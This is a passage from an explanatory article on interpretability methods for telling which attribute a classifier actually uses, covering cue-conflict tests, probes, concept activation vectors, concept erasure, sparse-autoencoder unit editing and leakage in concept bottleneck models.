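Human editing can change more than the intended attribute. The crowdworkers often rewrote a large part of a review, and the judges checked only the four aspects and the overall rating. For example, removing every mention of the food probably also made the review shorter.

### Texture against shape

The choice of test can affect the conclusion, as it did in a long-running dispute about image classifiers. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) asked whether convolutional networks (CNNs, a common type of image classifier) recognise objects by shape or by surface texture. They first removed texture by turning objects into black silhouettes or line drawings. The networks did much worse than people on these pictures, but the researchers did not consider this decisive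 because networks often do badly on any unfamiliar kind of picture.

They then built 1,280 conflict pictures with style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. One of them had the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. People and networks sorted the pictures into 16 categories. The following figures cover only the answers that matched either the shape or the texture:

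| | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object that these pictures favour texture for networks and shape for people. Style transfer copied colour and pieces of outline along with the texture, and it covered the background as well as the object, so the texture took up more of the picture than the shape did. People, meanwhile, answered by clicking on icons showing each category's silhouette. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) adds that people had trouble recognising the textures. Agreement was 0.73 for the shapes in these pictures but only 0.29 for the textures, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. People may therefore have chosen shape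 partly because it was the only attribute they could recognise.

Burgert and colleagues suppressed one attribute at a time in 800 ordinary photographs. They cut each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt global shape, and used a 6-by-6 grid to disrupt local shape as well. A smoothing filter that mostly preserves edges reduced texture, and conversion to greyscale removed colour. The table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original photographs:

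| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP (trained on pictures with text) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

They conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape. In tests using the same method, classifiers trained on medical images depended more on colour, and those trained on satellite images depended more on texture.

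These results contradict the conflict test less directly than the two titles suggest. A conflict test shows which attribute determines the output when the two disagree, while suppression shows whether the model stays accurate without one of them. Suppose a grader gives a weight of 3 to length and 1 to correctness. On a conflict pair, the long wrong answer scores 2 points higher, so the test finds that the grader always follows length. If both answers have the same length, the correct one scores 1 point higher, so suppressing length does not lower accuracy. Burgert and colleagues call the loss of accuracy "reliance", but a model's output can change considerably before its accuracy does.

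Their comparison between attributes is also uneven. By their own measurements on a similar setting, the smoothing filter left 52% of the texture in place, while shuffling a 6-by-6 grid left only 18% of the shape. The drop for local shape may be larger partly because shuffling removed more of it. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces, which brings back the problem of unfamiliar pictures that led Geirhos and colleagues to use conflict pictures. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge both the incomplete suppression and the artificial edges.

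The two studies disagree partly because they define texture differently. Geirhos and colleagues count a picture of many bottles side by side as a texture, although each bottle has a shape. Burgert and colleagues would therefore call some of these textures local shape. Neither study gives evidence that the basic ResNet-50 depends mainly on an object's overall outline. But the shuffling result is evidence that texture alone is not enough, because the network lost almost three quarters of its accuracy even though the pieces kept their texture.

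### Attributes nobody thought to test

Someone has to name the attributes before running any of these tests. A conflict test between texture and shape cannot show that a network used colour. If the elephant skin is grey, colour may explain some of the answers counted as texture.

Answers that match neither attribute can be a sign that something else influences the classifier. In the example with three colours and three shapes, if size varied independently, a classifier that judged by size would often give answers that matched neither colour nor shape. Geirhos and colleagues left such answers out of their percentages, so the shares for shape and texture add up to 100% whatever else influenced the networks.

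With only two possible labels, this warning disappears, because every answer on a conflict input matches one attribute or the other. Suppose the company tests its grader on short correct answers and long wrong ones, and all the long answers happen to contain bullet points. A grader that rewards bullet points and ignores length would choose the long answer every time, and the company would wrongly conclude that it judges by length. The company could catch the mistake by lengthening an answer with plain sentences. If the grade did not change, something other than length must have determined the grader's choices in the conflict test.

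## Finding the attribute in use from inside the model

A company with access to its grader's parameters can also examine the activations, the numbers each layer of the network passes to the next. The usual tool is a probe trained to predict an attribute from those activations. A successful probe shows that the model encodes the attribute, but not that the model's output depends on it.

### Encoded but not used

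Suppose the grader's last layer has two activations. The first is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and the second is 1 for a long answer and −1 for a short one. The score equals the first activation. A probe on this layer can predict length perfectly, even though changing an answer's length would never change its score.

Trained networks keep a good deal of information they don't use. Hermann and Lampinen trained image networks to classify pictures by shape, colour or texture. The three attributes varied independently, so only the one being classified helped. Training made the other two harder to decode than in an untrained network, but probes still decoded them better than chance. Probes could also decode colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, which had not learned to use any attribute.

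In their experiment with lists of 32 bits, probes could read the easy attribute fairly well even when it matched the label only half the time, which made it useless for predicting the label. They could read the XOR-type attribute reliably only when the network relied on it. Being able to read an attribute may therefore be better evidence of use when the attribute is hard to compute, presumably because a network rarely computes a hard attribute by accident. But shortcut attributes are usually easy to compute. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) also found that in BERT a probe's performance was not correlated with how much the task depended on the property.

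An attribute that currently has no effect on the output may regain one after a small change to the model. In *Hidden not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) trained small networks to compress 16 attributes into four activations and reconstruct them, then trained them to stop reporting one attribute. Where that attribute shared an axis with another, the suppressed output scored 0.505 at showing whether the attribute was present, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Restoring a single number, the output's bias, raised the score to 0.815. The researchers had frozen the layer that encodes the attributes, so the information was bound to survive. When that layer could change as fast as the rest, a linear probe's score fell from 0.867 to 0.511.

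### Derivatives along a concept direction

To test for use, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, measure how the output responds when the activations move in the direction of an attribute. For stripes, they collect pictures of striped things and random pictures, and train a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their activations in one layer. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is the concept activation vector, $v$. If $g(x)$ is the layer's activations for input $x$ and $h_k$ is the rest of the network's output for class $k$, the sensitivity of the output to the concept is

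$$S(x)=\lim_{\epsilon\to0}\frac{h_k(g(x)+\epsilon v)-h_k(g(x))}{\epsilon}=\nabla h_k(g(x))\cdot v.$$

The TCAV score (for "testing with concept activation vectors") is the fraction of inputs in class $k$ for which $S(x)$ is positive. A score near 1 for stripes and zebras means that moving the activations towards "striped" raises the network's zebra output for nearly every zebra picture. Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and discard concepts whose scores do not differ reliably from 0.5. This helps rule out meaningless directions, but a direction that combines two attributes can still pass.

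This can happen in the toy grader. Suppose the tester computes $v$ as the average activations of long answers minus those of short ones, a common alternative to training a classifier. If half the examples are long and correctness and length agree in 90% of them, the long answers average 0.8 on the correctness activation and 1 on the length activation, and the short ones average −0.8 and −1. The "length" direction therefore points along (0.8, 1), about 39° away from the true one. Moving along it raises the score of every answer, so length gets the maximum TCAV score of 1 even though the grader ignores length. If the attributes agreed in only 60% of the examples, the direction would be (0.2, 1) and the TCAV score would still be 1, because TCAV counts only the sign of $S(x)$.

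*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) reports this effect in networks trained on computer-drawn shapes. When colour and shape varied independently, the directions for "red" and "triangle" were not positively associated. When triangles were the only red shapes, the directions became slightly similar, and when red and triangle only occurred together, they were nearly the same. For the class "striped triangles", which does not depend on colour, only stripes and triangles had high TCAV scores across several layers when colour and shape varied independently. When triangles were the only red shapes, red also had a high score.

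Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the network probably did not use red, because it correctly classified all 2,374 test images containing striped triangles. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a network could give red some positive weight and still classify all these images correctly. Recolouring the triangles and watching the output would be a more direct test. The experiment does show that a high TCAV score can't establish which of two attributes a network uses when their directions are similar.

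Concept vectors can also mislead for reasons unrelated to training correlations. In one of Nicolson and colleagues' networks, the score for "cross" suggested a positive influence in one layer and a negative one in the next, even though probes classified shape from both layers with over 93% accuracy.

Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, tried to separate concept vectors that had become similar, such as "beard" and "necktie" in the CelebA portraits. They put the vectors, each scaled to length 1, in the rows of a matrix $C$ and added a penalty to the loss that produces them:

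$$L_{\text{orth}}=\lVert CC^\top-I\rVert_F^2.$$

The off-diagonal entries of $CC^\top$ are the cosines of the angles between vectors, so the penalty is zero when every pair is at right angles. The vectors became almost perpendicular and still separated pictures with a concept from pictures without it nearly as well as before. But perpendicular vectors can still misrepresent the network, because it may store beards and neckties along overlapping directions.

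A better remedy is to choose examples that differ only in the attribute under test. In the toy grader, comparing long correct answers with short correct ones gives the direction (0, 1), along which the score does not change. The examples don't have to come from the training data, because Kim and colleagues allow the tester to supply new ones. The tester must still know which other attributes to keep equal.

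### Removing an attribute and watching the output

Elazar and colleagues proposed amnesic probing, which removes an attribute from the activations and checks whether the model gets worse at its task. If it does, the model supposedly used the attribute. An early removal method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a linear probe for the attribute, removes the direction the probe uses from the activations, and repeats until no linear probe can predict the attribute.

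This works only if the probe's direction represents only the intended attribute. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved that a probe can also use a correlated attribute, even when the intended attribute can be read perfectly on its own. They assume that training maximises the probe's margin, the distance from its boundary to the nearest example.

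Change the toy grader slightly, so that the length activation can take larger values. Most answers are either long and correct, with activations (1, 1), or short and wrong, with (−1, −1). A few are conflict inputs of more extreme length: long wrong answers at (−1, 3) and short correct ones at (1, −3). A probe that uses only the length activation separates long answers from short ones perfectly, with a margin of 1. A probe that weights both activations equally also separates them perfectly, but with a margin of about 1.41, because

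$$\frac{1+1}{\sqrt2}=\frac{-1+3}{\sqrt2}=\sqrt2.$$

Maximising the margin therefore produces a "length" probe that is half about correctness.

Let $\theta$ be the angle between the direction that the tester removes and the direction for correctness. If $c$ and $l$ are the two activations, the grader's score was $c$ before the removal. Afterwards it is

$$c\,\sin^2\theta-l\,\sin\theta\cos\theta.$$

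| Angle $\theta$ | Weight on correctness | Weight on length | Score of a long correct answer at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 75° | 0.93 | −0.25 | 0.68 |
| 60° | 0.75 | −0.43 | 0.32 |
| 45° | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.00 |
| 30° | 0.25 | −0.43 | −0.18 |

At 90°, the removal deletes only length. At 45°, the angle of the maximum-margin probe, it gives every ordinary answer a score of zero, so the grader performs at chance on these answers. A researcher using amnesic probing would conclude that the grader had relied on length, when it had in fact ignored it. The removal also makes the grader start relying on length, with a negative weight.

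Kumar and colleagues observed both effects in trained models. They trained classifiers on data where one attribute always had the same value, so the classifiers did not use it, and then removed that attribute. One task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the attribute was the presence of words such as "never". The classifier still worked when the attribute and the label were uncorrelated in the data used for removal, but at every other level of correlation its accuracy eventually fell to chance. Accuracy also fell below 60% on two tasks with tweets.

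In a synthetic task, the attribute was sentence length, which the researchers could edit directly. When length and label agreed 80% of the time, they stopped removing the attribute once accuracy began to drop. Editing the length then changed the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the removal started. They recommend first trying any removal method on a classifier known not to use the attribute. If that classifier's accuracy drops, a similar drop in the classifier under test is weak evidence that it uses the attribute.

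Repeated projection is especially destructive because it deletes a new direction in each round. *LEACE* (2023) introduced a method of the same name that makes the smallest change after which no linear classifier can predict the attribute better than a constant guess. If the attribute $z$ of each input is known, a version of the method is

$$x'=x-\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x,z)}{\mathrm{Var}(z)}\,(z-\mathbb{E}[z]),$$

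where $x$ stands for the activations. It subtracts whatever part of each activation a straight-line fit can predict from the attribute. The standard version does not need to know $z$ for new inputs.

LEACE avoids the damage of repeated rounds, but erasing one attribute can still change the activation for the other. In the original toy grader, with both activations at 1 or −1 and 90% agreement, the length activation becomes zero and the correctness activation becomes $c-0.8\,l$. Long correct answers now score 0.2 and short correct ones score 1.8. All the scores still have the right sign, so accuracy on noiseless activations would not change, but most scores are so close to zero that a little noise would cause errors. If the two attributes always agreed, LEACE would remove both completely.

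He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that if a label and an attribute are associated, an erasure can't hide the attribute from linear probes both overall and within each label unless it also destroys the linear information about the label. In the example above, long and short answers have the same average score overall after LEACE, so a linear probe trained on all answers can't find length. But among the correct answers alone, a score of 0.2 always means "long" and 1.8 always means "short". *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) proposes an erasure that keeps information about the label while hiding the attribute overall. By the theorem, linear probes must still be able to find some of the attribute within labels.

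The alternative from He and colleagues removes only the average differences within each label. In the toy grader, long and short correct answers differ only in the length activation, as do long and short wrong answers. The method therefore deletes that activation and leaves the score alone, which is the right result for a grader that ignores length. The researchers designed it to hide sensitive attributes in shared medical-image data, not to find out what a classifier uses. It requires examples of all four combinations of label and attribute, but the company's 1,000 pairs contain no conflict inputs.

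So far the toy network has stored its two attributes on separate activations, and correlations in the examples have tilted the learned directions. A network may also store two attributes along overlapping directions. If $\rho$ is the cosine of the angle between them, deleting one direction leaves a fraction $1-\rho^2$ of the other's squared length, which is 75% at 60° and 50% at 45°. In 30 of Samanta and colleagues' networks, the two attributes pointed in opposite directions. Deleting one attribute's direction raised the average squared error for the other from 0.020 to 0.046, and LEACE raised it to 0.044.

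A slanted projection can remove one direction and keep the other intact, provided that the two do not lie on the same line. However, it must magnify some activations by a factor of at least $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, where $\rho$ is the cosine of the angle between the directions. This factor is 1.4 at 45° and 5.8 at 10°, so at 10° small errors in the activations could grow nearly sixfold. The tester would also need an accurate direction for the attribute to be kept, which is hard to find from correlated examples.

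### Saliency maps and shortcuts nobody suspected

A saliency map shows the derivative of the output with respect to each pixel of a picture, $\partial h_k/\partial x_{a,b}$, where $a$ and $b$ give the pixel's position. The tester does not need to name an attribute to make one. If the bright parts of a map for "cow" lie on the grass, the classifier may be using the background.

An importance map shows which parts of the input affect the output, but not which attribute of those parts matters. A bright patch on an elephant's skin could mean that the classifier relies on texture, colour or the outline of a fold. Some attributes have no particular location. If a grader scored answers by counting words, deleting any word would lower the score by the same amount, so the map would be uniform and no word would look suspicious. Kim and colleagues also cite work in which networks with randomised weights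 produced maps similar to those of trained networks.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations reveal a shortcut to someone who does not know what to look for. They added artificial signals to image datasets and trained models that verifiably relied on them. They then tested three kinds of explanation: importance maps, concept activation vectors, and rankings of the training examples that most influenced a prediction. None was effective when the user did not already know the signal, especially if the signal was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Importance maps also sometimes suggested that a model relied on a signal when it did not.

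A false alarm wastes an investigation, but a missed shortcut may do more harm, because a normal-looking map could persuade a company to stop searching. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), which proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on this task, is more optimistic. According to its subtitle, some "may be effective" for unknown correlations.

### Sorting the units of a classifier by hand

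Sparse autoencoders offer another way to search without naming an attribute first. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activations $x$ as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large dictionary:

$$x=\sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i+b+\epsilon(x).$$

Each $v_i$ is a fixed direction, and its unit's activity $f_i(x)$ is zero on most inputs because training penalises activity. The term $b$ is a constant, and $\epsilon(x)$ is the part the sum does not reproduce. People can often tell what a unit responds to by reading the text on which it is most active.

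Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used such units to repair a classifier whose training data had no conflict inputs. They trained it on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender and profession both predicted every label. The classifier was built on Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. Their method, called SHIFT, has three steps and an optional fourth:

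1. Estimate how much the classifier's loss would change if each unit's activity were set to zero, and keep the units that matter. There were 67.
2. Have a person inspect each unit and judge whether it is relevant to the task. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant, including units that promote words associated with women.
3. Set the irrelevant units to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same biographies with those units still off.

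The researchers then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses. The gender column shows how often its answers matched the person's gender. The ideal score is 50%.

| Classifier | Accuracy for profession | Accuracy for gender | Profession accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before SHIFT | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After removing the units | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
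| After removal and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Half of the test biographies match the training pattern, so an answer that is right about profession is also right about gender. In the other half, each answer is right about only one of them. The two accuracies therefore imply that the original classifier was right about profession in roughly 99% of the matching biographies and a quarter of the others. Removing the units lowered the first figure to about 92.5%, where gender had helped, but raised the second to about 84.5%, where gender had misled the classifier.

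SHIFT could separate gender from profession because the inspectors interpreted the units using examples from a large general collection of text, where many women are not nurses, rather than the biographies. When the researchers instead switched off 55 ordinary neurons, chosen using gender labels on balanced data, accuracy for profession rose only to 75.5%. They could interpret almost none of the neurons by hand.

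The experiment is less conclusive about whether the method can find shortcuts nobody suspects. The method does not require anyone to name the shortcut, but Marks and colleagues had chosen gender and knew it was there. Gender also leaves obvious traces in a biography, such as pronouns. A unit for length or for a confident tone might be harder to recognise as irrelevant. The autoencoders also failed to reproduce 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations, and an inspector can't judge an attribute represented only in the missing part.

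Later work has repeated the test with other methods. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) automates SHIFT to compare the quality of autoencoders, and adds a dataset of Amazon reviews. One version chooses units with a probe trained to predict the shortcut, so someone must already know the shortcut and have labeled it. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) finds the important units by training a sparse linear classifier on them, then has people pick out the ones related to gender. Its accuracies for profession were comparable to SHIFT's and sometimes slightly better, and its accuracy for gender stayed near 50%. The result therefore does not depend on one way of ranking units. However, the 2026 test again used gender in biographies, so it provides little evidence about how reliable the units are for less visible attributes.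 Researchers have also edited reward models through such units.

### Probes that learn the wrong attribute

A probe is itself a classifier trained on examples, so it may rely on the wrong attribute for the same reasons as the model being probed. This is a serious problem when the attribute of interest is truth, because people can't always label the facts a model encodes.

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) tries to find a model's knowledge without labels. It presents each question twice, once followed by "Yes" ($x^+$) and once by "No" ($x^-$), and trains a probe $p$ on the activations to minimise

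$$\left[p(x^+)-\bigl(1-p(x^-)\bigr)\right]^2+\min\{p(x^+),p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The left-hand term is small when the probabilities of the two opposite answers add up to one. The right-hand term is small when the probe is confident that one of the answers is false. The hope was that few attributes other than truth would satisfy both conditions.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no attribute of the question. Let $h$ be 1 if the question has an even number of letters and 0 if it has an odd number. If a probe outputs $h$ for the "Yes" version and $1-h$ for the "No" version, the left-hand term of the loss is $[h-h]^2=0$. One of the two outputs is always 0, so the other term is also zero. This probe therefore has the same loss as a perfect truth detector, just as a correctness grader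 and a length grader have the same training loss when the two attributes always agree. The proof shows only that such probes exist. A linear probe on a real model's activations may be unable to compute the attribute, or training may not find a probe that does.

The researchers therefore tested what CCS finds when trained. They asked Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, whether film reviews were positive, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Without the extra words, CCS and two standard methods for finding patterns in unlabelled data identified the reviews' sentiment well. With the words added, accuracy for sentiment fell to 50%. The two standard methods separated the prompts by the added word, and so did many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values. The activations still contained the sentiment, but the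 added word was more prominent.

A more realistic version of the experiment added the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes learned to predict her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. This is less clear evidence than the result with random words, which had nothing to do with the question. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, which gave some reason to treat her opinion as the expected answer. In another test, the prompt described Alice's general views without giving her opinion on each example. Almost half of the CCS probes learned to predict her answers on the topic where her views mattered.

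Training a probe on labelled examples narrows down which attribute it detects but may not settle the question. Suppose a company trains a lie detector on a model's activations, using examples in which every false statement, and no true one, follows an instruction to lie. The probe can fit all the labels by detecting the instruction. To find out whether it does, the company would need to test it on inputs where the two attributes conflict, such as false statements made without an instruction to lie and true statements made despite one.

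## Why predicting named concepts does not settle the matter

Engineers can build named attributes, or concepts, into a model instead of using probes to search for them afterwards. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of concepts and then predicts the label from those predictions alone. For example, it might predict a bird's wing colour and bill shape, then use those predictions to identify the bird. Koh and colleagues introduced the current version in 2020. If such a model worked as intended, its decisions would depend only on the listed concepts, so nobody would have to search for the attribute behind a decision.

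### Training a bottleneck

Let $g$ be the part that predicts concepts from an input $x$, and $f$ the part that predicts the label from those concepts, so that the model's output is $f(g(x))$. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) describe in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* the three training methods that Koh and colleagues proposed. In independent training, $g$ learns to predict the true concepts $c$, and $f$ separately learns to predict the label $y$ from the true concepts. In sequential training, $g$ learns first and $f$ then learns from $g$'s predictions. Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise

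$$\lambda\,L_c\bigl(g(x),c\bigr)+L_y\bigl(f(g(x)),y\bigr),$$

where $L_c$ is the loss on the concepts, $L_y$ is the loss on the label, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count. With $\lambda=0$ the result is an ordinary classifier.

One advantage of this design is that, if $f$ is a weighted sum, anyone can see how much each concept contributed to the label. Another is that a person who notices a wrong concept can correct its value by hand and rerun $f$. Some recent software works the same way, with a language model answering fixed questions about an input and a rule turning the answers into an action.

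Splitting the task can help a lot when the concepts fully determine the label. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring What Matters* with pictures of completed Sudoku boards. The 27 concepts were whether each row, column and block contained every digit once, and a board was valid exactly when all 27 were true. The models could leave uncertain boards to a person, with a target of 99% accuracy on the rest. The concept bottleneck model labelled 80% of the boards, compared with 3% for an ordinary network.

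### Concepts learned from the wrong attribute

Like a probe, the concept predictor $g$ can learn a correlated attribute instead of the intended one. If black wings and black bills always occur together in the training pictures, a "wing colour" predictor that uses the bill will be as accurate on training and held-out pictures as one that uses the wings.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) summarises two studies of what concept predictors rely on. Margeloiu and colleagues (2021) used saliency maps to show that an accurate concept predictor may not rely only on the part of the picture that the concept describes. Raman and colleagues reported that concept predictions may not reflect where a concept is located in the input. Changing a bird's bill in the picture while leaving its wings alone would be a stronger test.

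Correcting concepts by hand helps only when the error is visible. If a model predicts "black wings" for a brown-winged bird with a black bill, a person would notice the mistake. If the wings are also black, the prediction is right, and nothing suggests that the model based it on the bill.

### A label hidden in the decimals

Most concept bottleneck models pass on a probability for each concept, such as 0.6 or 0.9, instead of a yes or no. The exact number can carry information beyond the concept's true value, which is called leakage.

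Suppose the company rebuilds its answer grader with one concept, whether an answer shows its working. Half the answers show working, and half of each group are correct, so the true concept is useless for grading. After joint training, the model might behave like this:

| Answer | True concept | Predicted concept | Verdict | Verdict after a person confirms the concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working, correct | 1 | 0.9 | Correct | Correct |
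| Working, wrong | 1 | 0.6 | Wrong | Correct |
| No working, correct | 0 | 0.4 | Correct | Wrong |
| No working, wrong | 0 | 0.1 | Wrong | Wrong |

Rounding the predictions gives the right concept every time, and a label predictor with thresholds at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 also grades every answer correctly from the unrounded values. An inspector would read 0.6 as mild uncertainty about whether the working is there. If the inspector confirms that it is, the value becomes 1 and the verdict on a wrong answer changes to "correct". Confirming every concept would lower the grader's accuracy from 100% to 50%, even though every confirmation was right.

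The joint loss can favour this behaviour. A perfectly confident concept predictor would have a concept loss of 0, but the label predictor could then do no better than chance, with a label loss of $\ln 2\approx0.693$. The leaking predictor has a concept loss of 0.308, the average of $-\ln0.9$ and $-\ln0.6$, and its label loss can approach zero. Leaking therefore gives the lower total loss whenever $0.308\lambda<0.693$, or $\lambda<2.25$. Raising $\lambda$ may only move the information into later decimals. If the four predictions were 0.99, 0.98, 0.02 and 0.01, the concept loss would be 0.015 and leaking would give the lower total loss until $\lambda$ reached about 46, provided that the label predictor could distinguish such close values.

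Sequential training can leak as well. If the working in wrong answers is harder to follow, the concept predictor will score it with less confidence, and the label predictor can learn to treat low confidence as a sign of a wrong answer. Independent training avoids this because it trains the label predictor only on zeros and ones.

According to Espinosa Zarlenga, Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) showed that continuous concept values let a label predictor exploit information about the label or about other concepts. *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) describes the test suggested by this line of work, which is to keep only concepts known to be irrelevant to the task and measure how much label accuracy remains. Accuracy well above chance means that the concept predictions carry information beyond the concepts they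 name.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) report a case of this kind in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*. In one set of pictures, the label was an object's shape and the concepts were other properties that only weakly predicted it. A standard concept bottleneck model still identified 99.9% of the shapes, while two variants that restrict what reaches the label predictor identified 24.2%.

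Ordinary accuracy figures do not reveal the problem. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on computer-drawn 3D shapes, the first with $\lambda=0.1$ and the second with $\lambda=0.01$. Both predicted every concept and label correctly. When the researchers replaced all the predicted concepts with their true values, the first model was as accurate as a label predictor trained on the true concepts. The second was 67 percentage points less accurate.

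They found other causes of leakage. Removing relevant concepts from the list increased it in 14 of 15 comparisons. Using a weighted sum as the label predictor when the true rule was more complicated increased it in 7 of 9 comparisons, since the concept predictions then had to make up for what the sum could not compute. Raising $\lambda$ reduced leakage but never eliminated it.

### Measuring leakage

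Parisini and colleagues measure leakage with mutual information $I(a,b)$, the number of bits by which knowing $a$ reduces uncertainty about $b$. The total uncertainty about $b$ is its entropy $H(b)$. With $\hat c_i$ for the prediction of concept $i$ and $c_i$ for its true value, the concepts-task leakage of that concept is

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i=\max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c_i,y)-I(c_i,y)}{H(y)}\right).$$

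In the grading example, the true concept carries no information about the label and the predicted one determines it, so the score is 1, the maximum. Interconcept leakage makes a similar comparison between two concepts. Let $N(a,b)$ be the mutual information of $a$ and $b$ divided by $\sqrt{H(a)H(b)}$, which keeps it between 0 and 1. Then

$$\mathrm{ICL}_{ij}=\max\bigl(0,\ N(\hat c_i,\hat c_j)-N(c_i,c_j)\bigr).$$

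The measure is positive when two concept predictions share more information with each other than the true concepts do. Parisini and colleagues, citing Heidemann and colleagues (2023), note that the extra information can improve a model's accuracy, because it gives the label predictor a second source when one concept prediction is poor.

The correlation between concepts-task leakage and the accuracy lost after corrections ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 across eight combinations of dataset and settings. The lowest value came from skin-lesion images, where leakage accounted for only about a quarter of the variation.

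Debole and colleagues propose a measure based on the irrelevant-concepts test. They sort the $k$ concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, weakest first. For each $\ell$ from 1 to $k$, they train one linear classifier on the first $\ell$ predicted concepts and another on the true values of the same concepts. Each classifier gets an F1 score, which combines the share of its positive predictions that are right with the share of real positives it finds. The measure is

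$$\mathrm{LEAK}=\frac{1}{kZ}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\max\left(F_1^{\text{pred}}(\ell)-F_1^{\text{true}}(\ell),\,0\right),$$

where $Z$ scales the maximum to 1. The gap should be near zero for the least relevant concepts unless their predictions leak. A linear classifier can place only one threshold on a single concept, however, so in the grading example it would get at most three of the four groups right. The measure would miss part of a leak that a more flexible label predictor could use in full.

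Both approaches can detect a concept learned from the wrong attribute only if the evaluation data separate the two attributes. Suppose the "wing colour" predictor uses only the bill and rounds its output to 0 or 1, and the task is to predict a species determined by the bill. On data where wings and bills always match, the predicted and true concepts are identical and the leakage is zero. On birds with every combination of wings and bills, the prediction determines the species but the true wing colour gives no information about it, so the concepts-task leakage is 1.

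Skirzyński and colleagues computed both information measures for four designs trained to sort pictures of fictional robots into two types by their body parts:

| Model | Concepts-task leakage | Interconcept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based | 0.002 | 0.000 |

A concept embedding model represents each concept with a list of numbers instead of one probability, and the probabilistic version represents it as an uncertain quantity. The figures come from one training run per model, so the small gap between 0.098 and 0.108 could be due to chance.

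The energy-based model's near-zero leakage is not a success, because until someone corrects a concept, the model predicts the label directly from the picture. Since the label does not depend on the concept predictions, they need not carry extra information about it. A user who reads the concepts as the reasons for the decision would be mistaken. On a different set of pictures, Almudévar and colleagues tested how much the internal representation revealed about properties outside the concept list. The energy-based model's representation removed 47% of the uncertainty about these properties, compared with 46% for an ordinary network's and 18% for a standard concept bottleneck's.

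The standard model's 0.052 probably overstates its problem. Its label predictor was trained on true concept values, and rounding the predicted concepts to 0 or 1 did not change its accuracy. The concept predictions contained the extra information, but the label predictor apparently did not use it.

### What corrections by hand recover

The robots also show when corrections help. An ordinary network classified 88% of them correctly. The table gives the accuracy of concept bottleneck models before corrections and after a perfectly informed person had corrected every uncertain robot:

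| Source of the concepts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The rule that determined the label | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| Parts that annotators would have listed from a sample | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| The same parts, labelled by an image-and-text model | 71.9% | 53.6% |
| A list written by a language model | 72.7% | 64.1% |

With the right concepts, corrections made the concept model more accurate than the ordinary network. But the annotators' list covered only six of ten foot shapes, because the other four were missing from the training sample. Corrections could not add concepts to the list, so even with every listed concept corrected, accuracy was 77% on robots with an unlisted foot shape, compared with 92% on the rest.

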